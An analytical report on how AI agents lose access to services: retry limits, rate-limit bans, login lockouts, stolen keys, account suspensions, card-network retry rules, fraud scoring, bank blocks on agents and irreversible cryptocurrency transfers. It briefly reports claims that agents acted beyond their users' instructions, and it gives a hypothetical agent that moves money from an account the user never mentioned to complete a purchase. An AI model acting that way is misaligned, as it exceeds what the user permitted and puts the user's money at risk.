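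The harness described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reads both the error code and the message to distinguish a short rate limit from an exhausted quota. Relying on the wording is fragile. For example, a harness may mistake "Weekly limit, try again in two days" for a short rate limit and keep retrying.

This harness never retries bad requests or authentication errors, such as those caused by a wrong or revoked key. AWS likewise tells customers to correct a client error before sending the request again. If nothing has changed, the next attempt will almost certainly fail and add to the agent's record of failures.

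Retries can also multiply unintentionally. In the same harness, the code that sends requests tries three times within each of six rounds, so one failure can produce 18 requests. If a less careful harness handled a wrong password this way, one mistake could become 18 failed logins, enough to trigger a lockout set at three, five or ten. The original harness gives up after about ten minutes if a person is watching and after an hour or more if nobody is, so unsupervised agents are likely to keep retrying longest.

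This is one developer's account of their own software. The developer judged that it met 11 of the 30 items on the paper's checklist and failed 14, and left five untested. Other harnesses may well retry things that this one doesn't.

### From waiting to a ban

Some services treat a 429 as a warning. GitHub's *Best practices for using the REST API* says that programs using the code-hosting site should obey the Retry-After header or the stated reset time, and otherwise wait at least a minute. If requests keep failing, the program should wait exponentially longer between attempts and eventually give up. GitHub may ban an integration (a program connected to its service) that keeps sending requests while over the limit, which could affect everyone who uses it.

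Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, automatically bans the IP address of a program that keeps exceeding the rate limit or doesn't slow down after a 429 error. The bans last from two minutes to three days and get longer with repeated violations. According to Binance's *Rate limits*, one group of its services always returns a 429 error instead of imposing a ban.

Interactive Brokers' *Pacing Limitations* describes a limit of ten requests a second in total for customers' programs. The broker puts the network address of any program that exceeds this in a "penalty box" for 15 minutes, long enough to send 9,000 requests at the permitted rate. Repeat offenders may be blocked until they resolve the problem. Another Interactive Brokers page with the same title gives a limit of 50 requests a second for each username, or ten for customers who connect through one of the broker's own tools, and a penalty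 of ten minutes. An agent that had read only the page with the higher limit could break the stricter one without knowing it.

In these cases the risk of exclusion, q, depends mainly on the harness. An agent's q is close to zero if its harness waits when required to, but the same agent may lose access within minutes if the harness keeps sending requests. A better harness can therefore remove most of this risk without improving the agent's performance on its task.

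### A hundred wrong passwords

Limiting the speed of guesses is not enough to protect a login. Someone guessing a random six-digit code that changes between guesses needs about 693,000 guesses for an even chance of success. At 20 guesses a second, that takes less than ten hours.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) therefore limit the number of failures as well. They are the American standards institute's rules for logging in to US government online services. Revision 4 of SP 800-63B, the part that covers logins, requires a service to disable a password, code generator or other login method after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account, unless the rules for that method specify otherwise. The user must link the method to the account again before using it.

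A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the chance is almost the same if the code changes between guesses. NIST says it chose the limit of 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery when people exceed the limit. Agencies may set a lower limit, and with five guesses the chance is one in 200,000. These odds apply only to random codes, because passwords that people choose are easier to guess. The limit also covers each account separately, so a service with millions of accounts needs other defences.

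A cap on failures per hour is much weaker over a long period. OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, from an older edition of a checklist for web developers, sets a limit of 100 failed attempts an hour on one account. That allows 876,000 attempts a year, which would give a 58% chance of guessing a changing six-digit code. OWASP also lists other controls, such as CAPTCHAs and location restrictions, so a service that followed its advice would not rely on the cap alone.

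NIST's limit of 100 consecutive failures hardly affects an honest agent that sometimes gets its login wrong, because NIST recommends resetting the count after a success. Even an agent that failed 80% of the time, independently on each try, would have only about a one in five billion chance of failing 100 times in a row. A lockout after three failures in a row would shut it out 51% of the time. But an agent that has stored an old password fails on every attempt. If it retries once a minute, it reaches NIST's limit in an hour and 40 minutes.

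Lockouts punish the account no matter who made the attempts, which is a serious drawback. If a service locks accounts after three failures, anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner with three wrong guesses. OWASP lists account lockout as an attack, alongside password guessing. Another NIST standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, notes that automatic lockouts are usually temporary for this reason. An agent can also lock out its own user by accident, for instance by retrying an old password after the user has changed it.

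The main alternative is throttling, which makes each further attempt slower. NIST suggests waits that grow as the account approaches the limit, for example from 30 seconds up to an hour. Suppose the wait starts at 30 seconds and doubles after each failure until it reaches an hour. A user who mistypes twice waits a minute and a half in total, but using all 100 attempts takes almost four days, which gives the owner or the service more time to notice. If the service never disabled the login, an attacker limited to one guess an hour would need about 79 years for an even chance against a six-digit code.

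Even with throttling, an attacker's guesses can still make the account's owner wait. NIST therefore also permits services to require a test for bots before each login attempt, or to judge attempts by signs such as network address, location and timing. These signs can help a service admit the owner from a familiar computer while delaying a stranger, but an agent working for the owner from a rented server may look more like a stranger.

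For fingerprint and face checks, NIST requires both delays and a limit on failed attempts. After five consecutive failures, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After 50, it must disable the fingerprint or face check and offer another method if the user has already set one up. The limits are ten and 100 for systems that can detect fakes, such as a photograph held up to the camera.

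### Revoked keys

API keys are too long to guess, so the main danger is that one leaks. Anyone who has the key can use it until the issuer revokes it, after which every request made with it fails. The owner can usually log in and create a replacement within minutes, but an agent without the owner's login needs someone to give it another key.

Many leaks happen because a programmer publishes code with the key still in it. Many issuers give their keys a recognisable format, such as a fixed prefix, so that leaked keys are easy to find. GitHub scans public code for these formats and automatically notifies the issuer of a match. The issuer then checks whether the key is real and decides whether to revoke it or contact the owner. The issuer can therefore revoke a key before its owner knows it has leaked.

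Scanning published code does not help when a key is stolen from somewhere else. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported that someone stole one of its API keys from a researcher's personal server in March 2026. A faulty login check had left the server open to the internet for several days. The key gave access only to publicly available models. Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits that an AI developer had given METR for free.

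Nobody at METR noticed at first, partly because its researchers normally run large tests and are used to odd rate-limit errors, many of them spurious. At the time, METR's dashboard did not show every user when the developer was rejecting requests for exceeding a limit. METR also received no bill that would have drawn attention to the spending, and it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

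Once METR realised that the extra usage did not come from its own tests, it traced the source, shut down the server and replaced every credential on it. It has since added spending alerts where possible and begun monitoring for unusual key use. It has also shortened the life of its credentials, which limits the damage even if nobody notices a theft. At the average rate of about $29,000 a day, a key that expired after one day would have cost roughly 5% of what the stolen key did. A hard spending cap also limits the loss. Anthropic's lowest standard tier, for example, caps spending at $500 a month.

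The case also shows why exclusion is a weak deterrent when it depends on someone noticing the misuse. The rate limits may have slowed the thief, but the key kept working. A stolen key lasts 20 days on average if the owner has a 5% chance of spotting the misuse each day, and two days if the chance is 50%.

### When a suspension reaches other services

AI developers also suspend the whole accounts of users who break their rules, and what a user loses depends on what else the account is for. In November 2026, a developer identified as Noah lost access to his Google account, which raised fears that a mistake with one of Google's AI products could lock people out of their email. Google said on 30 November, in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, that the suspension was a mistake and unrelated to his use of AI. Its automated systems, which look for signs of hijacking or abuse, had wrongly flagged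 his account.

TechRadar's *I'm not risking my Gmail account* reports that numerous developers set off false alarms while experimenting with Google's AI tools, and that many of the complaints involved people who had connected their Gemini subscriptions to other companies' software. This account is broader than Google's explanation and differs somewhat from it, but Google's covers one developer's case, so both could be true. TechRadar relies largely on users' posts, which do not show how many people lost accounts or why.

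One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar had lost ChatGPT and Claude accounts before and didn't much mind: "I'll just create a new one. But I'm not risking my Gmail account." A Google account is much harder to replace because it may hold decades of email, photos and files, and people also use it to sign in elsewhere, so even a small risk of losing it can matter. Someone who would pay $20,000 to keep their account, and who thinks using Gemini adds a one in 1,000 chance each month of losing it, is accepting an expected cost of $20 a month on top of any subscription.

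Google said that when people break the rules of Gemini or Antigravity, its coding app, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service. According to a Google engineer cited by TechRadar, the company also revised Antigravity's terms so that a violation leads to suspension from Antigravity alone. However, NDTV Profit notes that Google's general policy on AI use still allows it to restrict a user's whole account in some circumstances after repeated violations. The changes make one mistake less likely to affect a user's other services, but an agent that keeps repeating it could still put the user's email at risk.

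On 1 December, Google also began to expand text-message verification so that more users can reverse a suspension themselves. Those who can't may appeal. Google says it does not delete the contents of an account during a temporary lock. TechRadar describes the appeals process as largely automated and says it doesn't make clear to users what they did wrong.

A working appeals process lowers the effective risk of exclusion. For the agent with p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, if appeals quickly reversed half of all exclusions, the chance of eventual success would rise from 67% to 80%. This helps an unsupervised agent only if it can complete the appeal, which it may be unable to do if the process sends a text message to the phone number on the account, since that number usually belongs to a person. If nobody explains the suspension, the agent may also get its account back and repeat the behavior that got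 it suspended.

### Signed identities for web agents

A website often has only weak evidence of which bot it is dealing with. The bot's network address may change or belong to many users, and any other program can copy the name the bot gives. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, lets bots and agents prove their identity by signing their requests.

The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign details such as the website's name and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches, which shows that the signer had the private key. A copied signature would not work on a different website, or on the same one after it expired.

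A valid signature shows who controls the key, but not whether the agent is honest or competent. The website has to learn that from experience, and the signature lets it keep a record. Suppose a site bans any visitor after ten failures in total, and an agent fails three times a day. The agent reaches the limit on the fourth day if it signs its requests, but never reaches it if the site takes it for a new visitor each morning. Successes accumulate in the same way, so a site could offer higher limits to operators with a long, clean record.

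Creating a new pair of keys takes almost no money or effort, so a banned operator could start again under another identity. As with Friedman and Resnick's free names, signatures make exclusion an effective penalty only if websites treat unfamiliar keys with some suspicion.

The effect of banning a key also depends on how many agents share it. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents for different customers and signs all their requests with one key. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour on a given day, an average of ten misbehave each day, and a day with no incidents almost never happens. A site that banned the key after a single incident would shut out all 10,000 agents, nearly all of which had done nothing wrong. If the company used a separate key for each customer, the site could ban only the agents responsible, but the site would also have a lasting record of what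 each customer's agents had done.

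## Card payments, fraud flags and identity checks

A website needs signatures to recognise a returning agent, but every card payment includes a card number, which serves much the same purpose. Several organisations can record a failed attempt against that number.

### From the shop to the bank and back

Suppose an agent buys a $40 train ticket for its user and enters the user's card details on the seller's payment page. The seller's payment processor looks for signs of fraud and passes the request to the acquirer, the bank or payment company that handles the seller's card income. The acquirer sends it through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. The issuer checks the card, the balance and its own fraud score, then sends back an approval or a refusal with a reason code. This exchange, called an authorisation, usually takes a few seconds,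 and the money moves later.

If the issuer refuses, the seller and its processor may record the failure against the customer's account, device and network address. The card network counts repeated tries with the same card at the same seller, and the issuer sees the requests it receives for that card from all sellers. An agent that tries the same card at another shop therefore still has its earlier failures on record with the issuer. If it tries a different card at the same shop, those failures are not on the new card's record, but the shop may still have them. In the earlier model, shared records like these raise ℓ, the chance that one exclusion closes off the alternatives too.

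The agent may see only "payment failed", whether the processor blocked the request or the issuer refused it. If the connection drops after the issuer has approved the payment, the agent can't tell whether it went through, and trying again may repeat the purchase. Many processors let a program attach a unique reference to each purchase so that they can treat a repeat as the same payment, but an agent filling in a web form has this protection only if the seller has set it up.

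The seller can't treat an approval as final either, because the cardholder can dispute the payment weeks later and may get the money back. Most cryptocurrency transfers can't be reversed this way.

### Which declines allow another try

Visa sorts refusal codes into four categories. Category 1 means the issuer will never approve the payment, for instance because the card is stolen or the account is closed, and the seller must not try that card again. Category 2 covers problems that may pass, such as a low balance or a system failure, and Category 3 covers wrong details, such as an incorrect security code. Category 4 covers everything else. According to *Visa integrity fees*, a guide for sellers from the payment company Adyen, Category 4 includes the most common refusal, "do not honor", which gives the seller little idea of what went wrong.

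Visa charges for retries beyond a limit. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties*, which cites Visa's rules, gives the limit for Categories 2 to 4 as 20 retries in 30 days. Each further retry costs $0.10, or $0.25 if the payment crosses a border. In Category 1, the fee applies from the first retry. *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026), a payment processor's notice to sellers, reports that Visa raised the fee for payments between world regions from $0.15 to $0.25 in April 2026. According to the same notice, once a seller has 25,000 online declines for wrong details within 30 days, Visa charges the seller for every subsequent transaction.

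Sources differ on whether the limit is 15 or 20 retries. Visa's *Updates to Rules for Declined Transaction Resubmission* (2020) allowed 15 in 30 days, and Adyen still gives that number. PayPal gives both, stating that 15 retries are permitted and that fees begin after 20. A program that stops at 15 stays within both limits.

Visa also moves codes between categories. In 2021, it moved several from Category 1 to Category 2 because they could indicate a temporary problem, and sellers could lose sales if they were banned from retrying. More recently, it has made the opposite change to one code, "transaction not permitted to cardholder". *Changes to Visa response codes* (2026) warns sellers that from 25 October 2026 this code means the issuer will never approve the payment.

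Mastercard's rules are similar but stricter over short periods. After certain refusals, including those for stolen or expired cards, the seller must never send the same payment again with the same card number and expiry date. PayPal says Mastercard charges no per-breach fee for this rule but may investigate a seller that abuses it. For other refusals, Mastercard allows ten retries in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days, and in the US it charges $0.50 for each one after that. The daily limit was 20 until October 2022, according to Paya's *Mastercard Excessive Authorization Attempts*. Mastercard (2020) said the programme behind these fees was meant to protect the network.

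Mastercard also sends advice codes that tell the seller's software what to do next. If the cardholder has too little money, the code may recommend waiting from one hour to ten days, much like a website's Retry-After header. Another code means "do not try again". A seller that receives this code twice for the same card within 30 days pays a separate fee. TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards* says the fee now applies even if the amount was different.

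Suppose a US customer's payment is declined for insufficient funds and a faulty program retries it every minute for a day, sending 1,440 requests in total. On a Visa card, the first request and 20 retries are free and the rest cost about $142. On a Mastercard, the fees come to about $715. The networks charge the acquirer, which normally passes the cost to the seller. An agent that is shopping therefore pays nothing, but the seller has a good reason to block that customer. An agent that runs a shop and charges its customers' cards would pay the fees itself.

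Even then, the fees would only discourage retries that are unlikely to succeed. If a sale brings $5 in profit and a retry costs $0.50, another try is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 10%. An agent whose attempts succeed 20% of the time would keep retrying, at least until someone closed its account.

### Card testing

Repeated declines also look like card testing, in which thieves try many stolen or guessed card numbers to find out which ones work. Visa calls this enumeration and monitors it every month. Visa (2025) sets two thresholds for a seller: at least 300,000 suspected tests, and suspected tests making up at least 20% of its authorisation requests. Both approved and declined requests count. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, another processor notice, explains that a seller must reach both thresholds to enter the programme, and that Visa's own attack-detection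 system identifies which requests are tests.

A single agent is very unlikely to cause this. At one request a minute, it would make 43,200 requests in a 30-day month, so seven such agents would have to target one shop to pass 300,000. A shop that receives only 50,000 requests a month can't reach the threshold even if every request is a test. Small sellers have to rely on their own checks and those of their processors, which can stop a customer after a handful of declines.

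It is also unclear what a seller pays for exceeding the limit. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* (2025) says there were no fines for card testing at that time, but *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program* lists $8 per item from April 2025.

Visa's main measure covers fraud that gets through. Each month, Visa divides the number of fraud reports and disputes on a seller's online payments by the number of settled payments. Since April 2026, the limit in the US, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific has been 1.5%, down from 2.2%, and it applies only to sellers with at least 1,500 reports and disputes a month. PayPal puts the fine at $8 for each report or dispute, so a seller over the limit would be fined at least $12,000 a month. Sellers caught for the first time get three months' grace but have 15 days to submit a plan for fixing the problem.

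Acquirers have a tighter limit, 0.5% across all the sellers they serve. An acquirer close to this limit could want to drop a shop that is still within its own limit. The shop may then struggle to find another acquirer, because Mastercard keeps a list of sellers whose accounts were closed by their acquirers for reasons such as excessive fraud. Entries stay on the list for five years. Sellers who advertised through spam were once vulnerable in a similar way, because few banks would handle their payments. K is likely to be much higher for an agent that runs a shop than for one that only buys things.

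### Why most fraud flags are wrong

Long before a shop reaches Visa's thresholds, automatic checks determine which customers it serves. The simplest are velocity checks, which count events within a set period. A shop might refuse a device that has used five cards in an hour, or a card that has failed three times in ten minutes. Card issuers also run velocity checks, and PayPal lists them among the reasons for a temporary refusal.

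A fraud score combines many weaker signs into one number. Typical signs are the payment amount, delivery address, account age, network address and how quickly the buyer filled in the form. Developers usually fit the scoring model to past payments, some of which cardholders later reported as fraud. The seller or bank then picks a threshold and refuses or reviews every payment that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers.

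Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a fraud detection system flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent, and the system flags 90 of them, along with 999 of the 99,900 honest payments. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. The system is quite accurate in both groups, but there are so many more honest payments that even a 1% error rate produces about 11 false alarms for every fraud the system catches.

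Raising the threshold would increase the share of flags that are correct. If the change cut detection to 60% and false alarms to 0.1%, about 38% of flags would be correct, but the system would miss 40 frauds instead of 10.

Whether that is worth doing depends on what each mistake costs. If a fraudulent payment costs the seller $100 and refusing an honest customer costs $5, the original system saves $9,000 on the 90 frauds and loses $4,995 on the 999 honest customers. The seller saves money overall by refusing every flagged payment, even though 11 in 12 of the flagged customers are honest. At these costs, refusing a payment saves money on average whenever the chance of fraud is above about 5%.

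Such a system could flag a lawful agent far more often than an ordinary customer. The agent may pay from a rented server at three in the morning, complete a form in two seconds and retry immediately after an error. Suppose the system therefore flags 30% of honest agents' payments, compared with 1% of ordinary customers' payments. If each purchase is independent, an ordinary customer has an 18% chance of at least one flag in 20 purchases, while an agent is almost certain to get one. If fraud is no more common in agents' payments than in other payments, only about 0.3% of the flags on agents are correct.

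The seller may have little reason to fix this. If agents make 1,000 of the 100,000 payments, the system now wrongly flags about 1,290 payments, roughly 300 of them from agents. Those mistakes cost about $6,450, which is less than the $9,000 saved. A rule that refuses nearly a third of honest agents can remain profitable while agents are a small share of customers. It would stop being profitable if they became a large share, so growth in their numbers alone might lead the seller to treat them better.

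A seller can respond to a flag by asking for more evidence, such as a code sent to the cardholder's phone, instead of refusing the payment. Honest customers can usually provide it, but an unsupervised agent may be unable to, in which case the check has the same effect as a decline. If each flag also has a one in ten chance of leading to a closed account, the agent has a 3% chance of losing its account with each payment (q = 0.03) and only a 5% chance of keeping it through 100 payments. An ordinary customer, flagged 1% of the time, has a 90% chance of keeping theirs.

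PayPal's table places one of Visa's codes for suspected fraud in Category 2, so Visa's rules allow the seller to try again. But retrying can make matters worse, because each retry adds to the count used in the issuer's velocity checks.

### The identity check and the file behind it

Banks can link these suspicions to a named person. KYC ("know your customer") is the identity check that financial firms must make before they open an account. A US bank collects at least a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verifies their identity, for example with a passport or a credit agency's records. An agent has no legal identity, so it must use an account that belongs to a person or a company. The bank can also keep a rejected application and compare later ones with it.

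A customer passes this check once, at the start. The bank then keeps a file and monitors whether the account's activity fits what it knows about the customer. An account opened to receive a salary and pay rent will look odd if it starts sending 40 small transfers a night. A bank employee may look into the first alert, find an innocent explanation and note it in the file.

With the figures above, one flag raises the chance of fraud from 0.1% to about 8%, and a second raises it to 89%, but only if the two are independent. An agent's flags are often not independent, because one habit, such as working from a server at night, can cause all of them. The second flag then adds almost no information, but an employee who doesn't know that software is using the account could easily take it for confirmation.

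If the suspicion remains, a US bank must generally report suspicious activity involving $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, and it is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. The bank may also close the account, often with little explanation. This failure is particularly bad because the agent gets no error message to learn from, and the account holder bears the consequences.

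The customer can apply to another bank, which may not know about the report. But many US banks check shared records of accounts that other banks have closed for suspected fraud or unpaid debts, and the new bank will check the same name and identification number. K is therefore high but finite.

### US banks and AI agents in October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Axios reported that several large US banks had found AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the same day that major banks were blocking such agents, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. In many cases, customers had given the agents their usernames and passwords. Some agents had also contacted banks' call centres.

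IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out that the more alarming claim, that some agents seemed to act beyond their users' instructions, came from Axios alone. Axios's sources were anonymous, and Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named, said it had not seen any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

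Morgan Stanley has nonetheless begun to block outside agents, and JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup are restricting them too. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* includes Wells Fargo among the banks blocking agents, but Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* says only that the bank is dealing with the problem. The brokerage Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to log in for clients, including Meta's Muse. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocks "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week, a tiny number for a firm with millions of clients. He thinks few people use agents for their finances yet.

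Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are also updating their online service agreements to prohibit unauthorised automated access and specify who is liable, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. Many banks already required customers to log in themselves, so a customer can give an agent permission that the bank does not recognise. A banking industry source told Reuters that an agent's access can't automatically be called unauthorised if the customer willingly shared the password.

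The banks have trouble telling who is using a password, because the customer, the customer's agent and a thief all enter the same characters. Clues like the network address and typing speed can help, but they produce the false alarms described above. It is harder still for the banks to tell whether an agent is doing what the customer wanted, because the customer's instructions are usually in a conversation that the bank can't see.

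Tom's Hardware gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to buy something with a card that has no credit left. The agent logs in to the user's bank, moves money from an account the user never mentioned and completes the purchase. This could seem to the agent like a sensible response to a declined payment, and to the bank it would look like an ordinary transfer with a valid password. A refusal at one firm can thus lead an agent to take a riskier action at another.

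Companies can give agents limited access instead of blocking them. Citigroup doesn't let agents log in as customers, but it allows approved data companies to read account information with the customer's consent. Schwab is developing a connection that would let agents check balances and do research but not move money. It will use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, but the limit on what agents can do comes from the permissions Schwab sets, not from the standard.

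Read-only access removes most of the direct risk to the customer's money. It also gives customers less reason to hand over a password that gives full access. But it doesn't help customers who want an agent to pay bills, and they may keep sharing their passwords. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, has argued that a person should stay involved whenever money leaves an account. This would preserve the main safeguard, but the agent could not make payments unsupervised.

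Safety may not be the banks' only motive. Business Today notes that agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts elsewhere that pay more interest, which would deprive banks of cheap deposits. This suggests that banks may be slower to offer payment access than the risks alone would justify. Their safety concerns may still be valid. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents, and a bank that had to reimburse even a few customers for large transfers might lose more than it gained by admitting agents.

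### Payments tied to a person and a limit

Visa and Mastercard have designed schemes that let agents pay without holding a customer's ordinary card number or bank password. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. The signed message shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. The agent can also pass on details that let the shop recognise the customer.

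The protocol shows the shop which agent is contacting it and for whom. A companion service, Visa Intelligent Commerce, handles the spending limit. The cardholder confirms their identity and approves an instruction, for example to spend up to $200 on a flight. Visa gives the agent a token, a substitute for the card number, and can compare the payment request with the instruction.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to one registered agent and to the cardholder's consent. The cardholder can set limits on what the agent buys. The issuer can see that an agent made the request, so it doesn't have to infer this from typing speed.

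Suppose a cardholder lets an agent spend up to $150 a week on groceries. The agent orders $90 worth of food, receives an unclear error and tries again. If the first order went through, the limit blocks the second because it would bring the total to $180. Without a limit, ten successful orders would cost $900. The limit would not stop the agent from spending $90 on the wrong food, and the cardholder would then have to ask for a refund.

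Tokens also make exclusion less drastic for the cardholder, because the bank can cancel a misbehaving agent's token and leave the card working. The agent's developer has more to lose, because withdrawal of the agent's registration by the network could stop it from making payments for any of its users. As with a shared signing key, the effect depends on how well the network can distinguish one user's agent from another's.

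Fraud checks may also become fairer. Once a bank knows which payments come from agents, it can compare them with other agents' payments instead of with people's, so completing a form in two seconds would no longer look suspicious. If this cut the false-alarm rate on agents from 30% to 1%, the agent with 100 payments to make would have the same 90% chance of keeping its account as an ordinary customer. Neither scheme helps an agent that works for nobody, because a cardholder must approve each token and a bank must already have checked that cardholder's identity.

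## Cryptocurrency transfers that cannot be reversed

An agent that works for nobody can still hold cryptocurrency, because creating a wallet doesn't require a cardholder or a bank. But without a bank, the agent usually has nobody to ask for a refund if it pays the wrong person.

### From signature to finality

Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrency networks, keeps a public ledger of payments in its currency, ether. Anyone who has an address's private key, a long secret number, can spend the ether held at that address. To make a payment, wallet software writes a transaction with the amount and the recipient's address, then signs it with the key. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a guide on Ethereum's website, computers on the network check that the signature is valid and that the sender has enough ether, then add the transaction to a list of pending ones. They cannot check whether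 the sender meant to pay that recipient.

Every 12 seconds, Ethereum picks a validator, a participant who has deposited ether as security, to put pending transactions into a new block. Each later block counts as a further confirmation. For the first few minutes, a network fault can still remove a block from the ledger, although its transactions usually return in another one. A block reaches finality, meaning nobody can practicably reverse it, after two rounds of voting by validators who hold at least two-thirds of the deposits. Edgington, who coordinates work on speeding this up, says finality takes at least 768 seconds and averages 960 seconds, or 16 minutes. Attackers who reversed a final block would lose at least a third of all deposits, which is almost 13 million ether, or about $26 billion at $2,000 per ether.

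Finality mainly protects the recipient. The sender can try to replace a transaction while it is pending, but once it is in a block, the sender cannot cancel it or dispute it like a card payment. Recipients choose how long to wait before relying on a payment. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, runs a service for moving it between ledgers that normally waits about 15 minutes for finality. A faster version waits about 20 seconds but charges a fee and limits the total amount in transit.

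On Ethereum, an agent that loses its connection before learning whether a payment went through can safely send the same signed transaction again, because each transaction from an address has a serial number that the ledger accepts only once. If the agent instead writes a new transaction with the next number, it may pay twice.

### What a failed transaction costs

Many Ethereum transactions run a small program on the ledger, for instance to exchange one currency for another. These transactions can fail, for example because the price moved too far before the program ran. The sender still pays a fee, because the network did the computation. *Gas and fees*, another Ethereum guide, explains that the fee is the number of units of computation used, called gas, multiplied by the price per unit. The sender sets a limit on the gas. If the program runs out of gas before it finishes, the network undoes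 its changes but keeps the fee for the whole limit. A simple payment with too low a limit costs nothing, because the network rejects it before it reaches a block.

An agent trying to exchange currencies might set a gas limit of 185,000 units, about what an exchange needs. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026) gives an average gas price of about 0.5 gwei (billionths of an ether) for April 2026. With ether at $2,350, an attempt that uses the whole limit costs 22 cents. If 20% of attempts succeed, the agent spends about $1.09 per success, including the failed attempts. At 12 gwei, the price in an example in *Gas and fees*, each attempt would cost $5.22 and each success about $26.

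Other ledgers also charge for failed transactions, as Phantom's *Why did I pay gas for a failed transaction?* explains to users of its wallet, but their fees differ widely. In October 2026, *What Are USDT Fees Now?*, from the small independent price tracker GasFeesNow, put the fee for transferring the digital dollar USDT at less than a cent on Ethereum and between $2.03 and $4.26 on Tron, a rival ledger.

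Ethereum also has no equivalent of a 429 ("too many requests") error. When blocks are full, the minimum gas price rises by up to 12.5% per block, so it can increase tenfold in four minutes. An agent that keeps retrying during a rush therefore pays more for each failed attempt, and other users pay more for their transactions too.

### No bank to close the account

Wallet software creates an address by picking a random private key and calculating the address from it. Nobody has to approve or register the address. *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports creating about 12,000 addresses a second on a laptop with simple code. The replacement cost K of an address is therefore practically zero, apart from any money left in the old one. The agent still needs to get its first funds, and exchanges that sell cryptocurrency for ordinary money usually check the buyer's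 identity.

New addresses avoid some of the distrust that Friedman and Resnick predicted for free names, because a seller who has received a final payment doesn't need to trust the buyer. The buyer still has to trust the seller, so an agent with a new address will find it easier to buy things than to sell them.

Whether an agent is better off with a wallet or a bank account depends partly on the size of its payments. Suppose it makes 1,000 payments and sends ten to the wrong recipient. The bank recovers all ten, but each mistake has a one in ten chance of getting the account closed, and a replacement costs $2,000. The mistakes cost $2,000 on average. With a wallet, the agent loses all ten payments, which comes to $500 if they are $50 each and $50,000 if they are $5,000 each. The wallet is cheaper for payments below $200. Real banks don't recover every mistaken payment, which would raise that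 threshold.

### Payments to the wrong address

An Ethereum address has 40 characters, and people often copy one from their list of past transactions. In address poisoning, a fraudster plants a similar-looking address in that list and hopes the victim will copy it. Tsuchiya and colleagues searched records from July 2022 to June 2024 on Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain (BSC), a cheaper ledger of similar design. After each payment in one of the main digital dollars, their program looked for transfers in the next 20 minutes that involved an address whose first three and last four characters matched the real recipient's.

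The study found 270 million attempts against 17 million addresses. Victims made 6,633 payments to the fraudsters and lost at least $83.8 million. The detection program found 97% of the lookalike addresses in an outside set of known cases, with no false positives. The loss total is too low because it covers only a few currencies. It leaves out, for example, one payment of about $68 million in a token tied to bitcoin.

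For these fraudsters, the only penalty for a failed attempt was a small fee. On Ethereum, about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded. At roughly $1 per attempt, each success cost about $10,000 in fees and brought in $45,700 on average. The median was only $2,160, so most successes brought in less than $10,000, and the profit came from a few very large ones. The 30 largest accounted for two-thirds of victims' losses on Ethereum. One group spent $8.4 million to take $12.5 million, while another spent $2.7 million to take $29 million. The fraudsters would have lost money overall if the same attempts had cost more than about $4.60 each.

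Blockaid's *Address Poisoning* reports that an upgrade in December 2025 cut Ethereum's fees to about a sixth, and that the attempts Blockaid detected rose from 628,000 in November to 3.4 million in January. This fits the idea that fees had deterred the fraudsters, although two months of data can't rule out other causes. Blockaid also estimates that one attempt in 200 succeeds, about 50 times the rate that Tsuchiya and colleagues found on Ethereum. Blockaid's estimate covers more ledgers and a later period, but the company sells protection against this fraud and does not explain its method, so the earlier, peer-reviewed figure is more reliable.

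Estimates of the losses also vary with what researchers count. *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack* confirmed about $90 million in losses and estimated that the total could be up to $144 million. In *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum*, Dau, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted 4,209 mistaken payments worth $166 million between November 2022 and May 2025. They included more currencies, and about 42% of their total came from a single large payment that Tsuchiya and colleagues left out.

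These records don't show how many victims were people and how many were programs. Software can compare all 40 characters of an address, which few people do, so an agent that does this should be safer. But an agent told to pay the same supplier as last week might copy the address from the wallet's history and make the same mistake.

Payments can also be lost without fraud. Tsuchiya and colleagues found 681 payments that apparently went to mistyped addresses, at a cost of $5.5 million. Most likely nobody has the private key to such an address, and without it the money can't be sent back.

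### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

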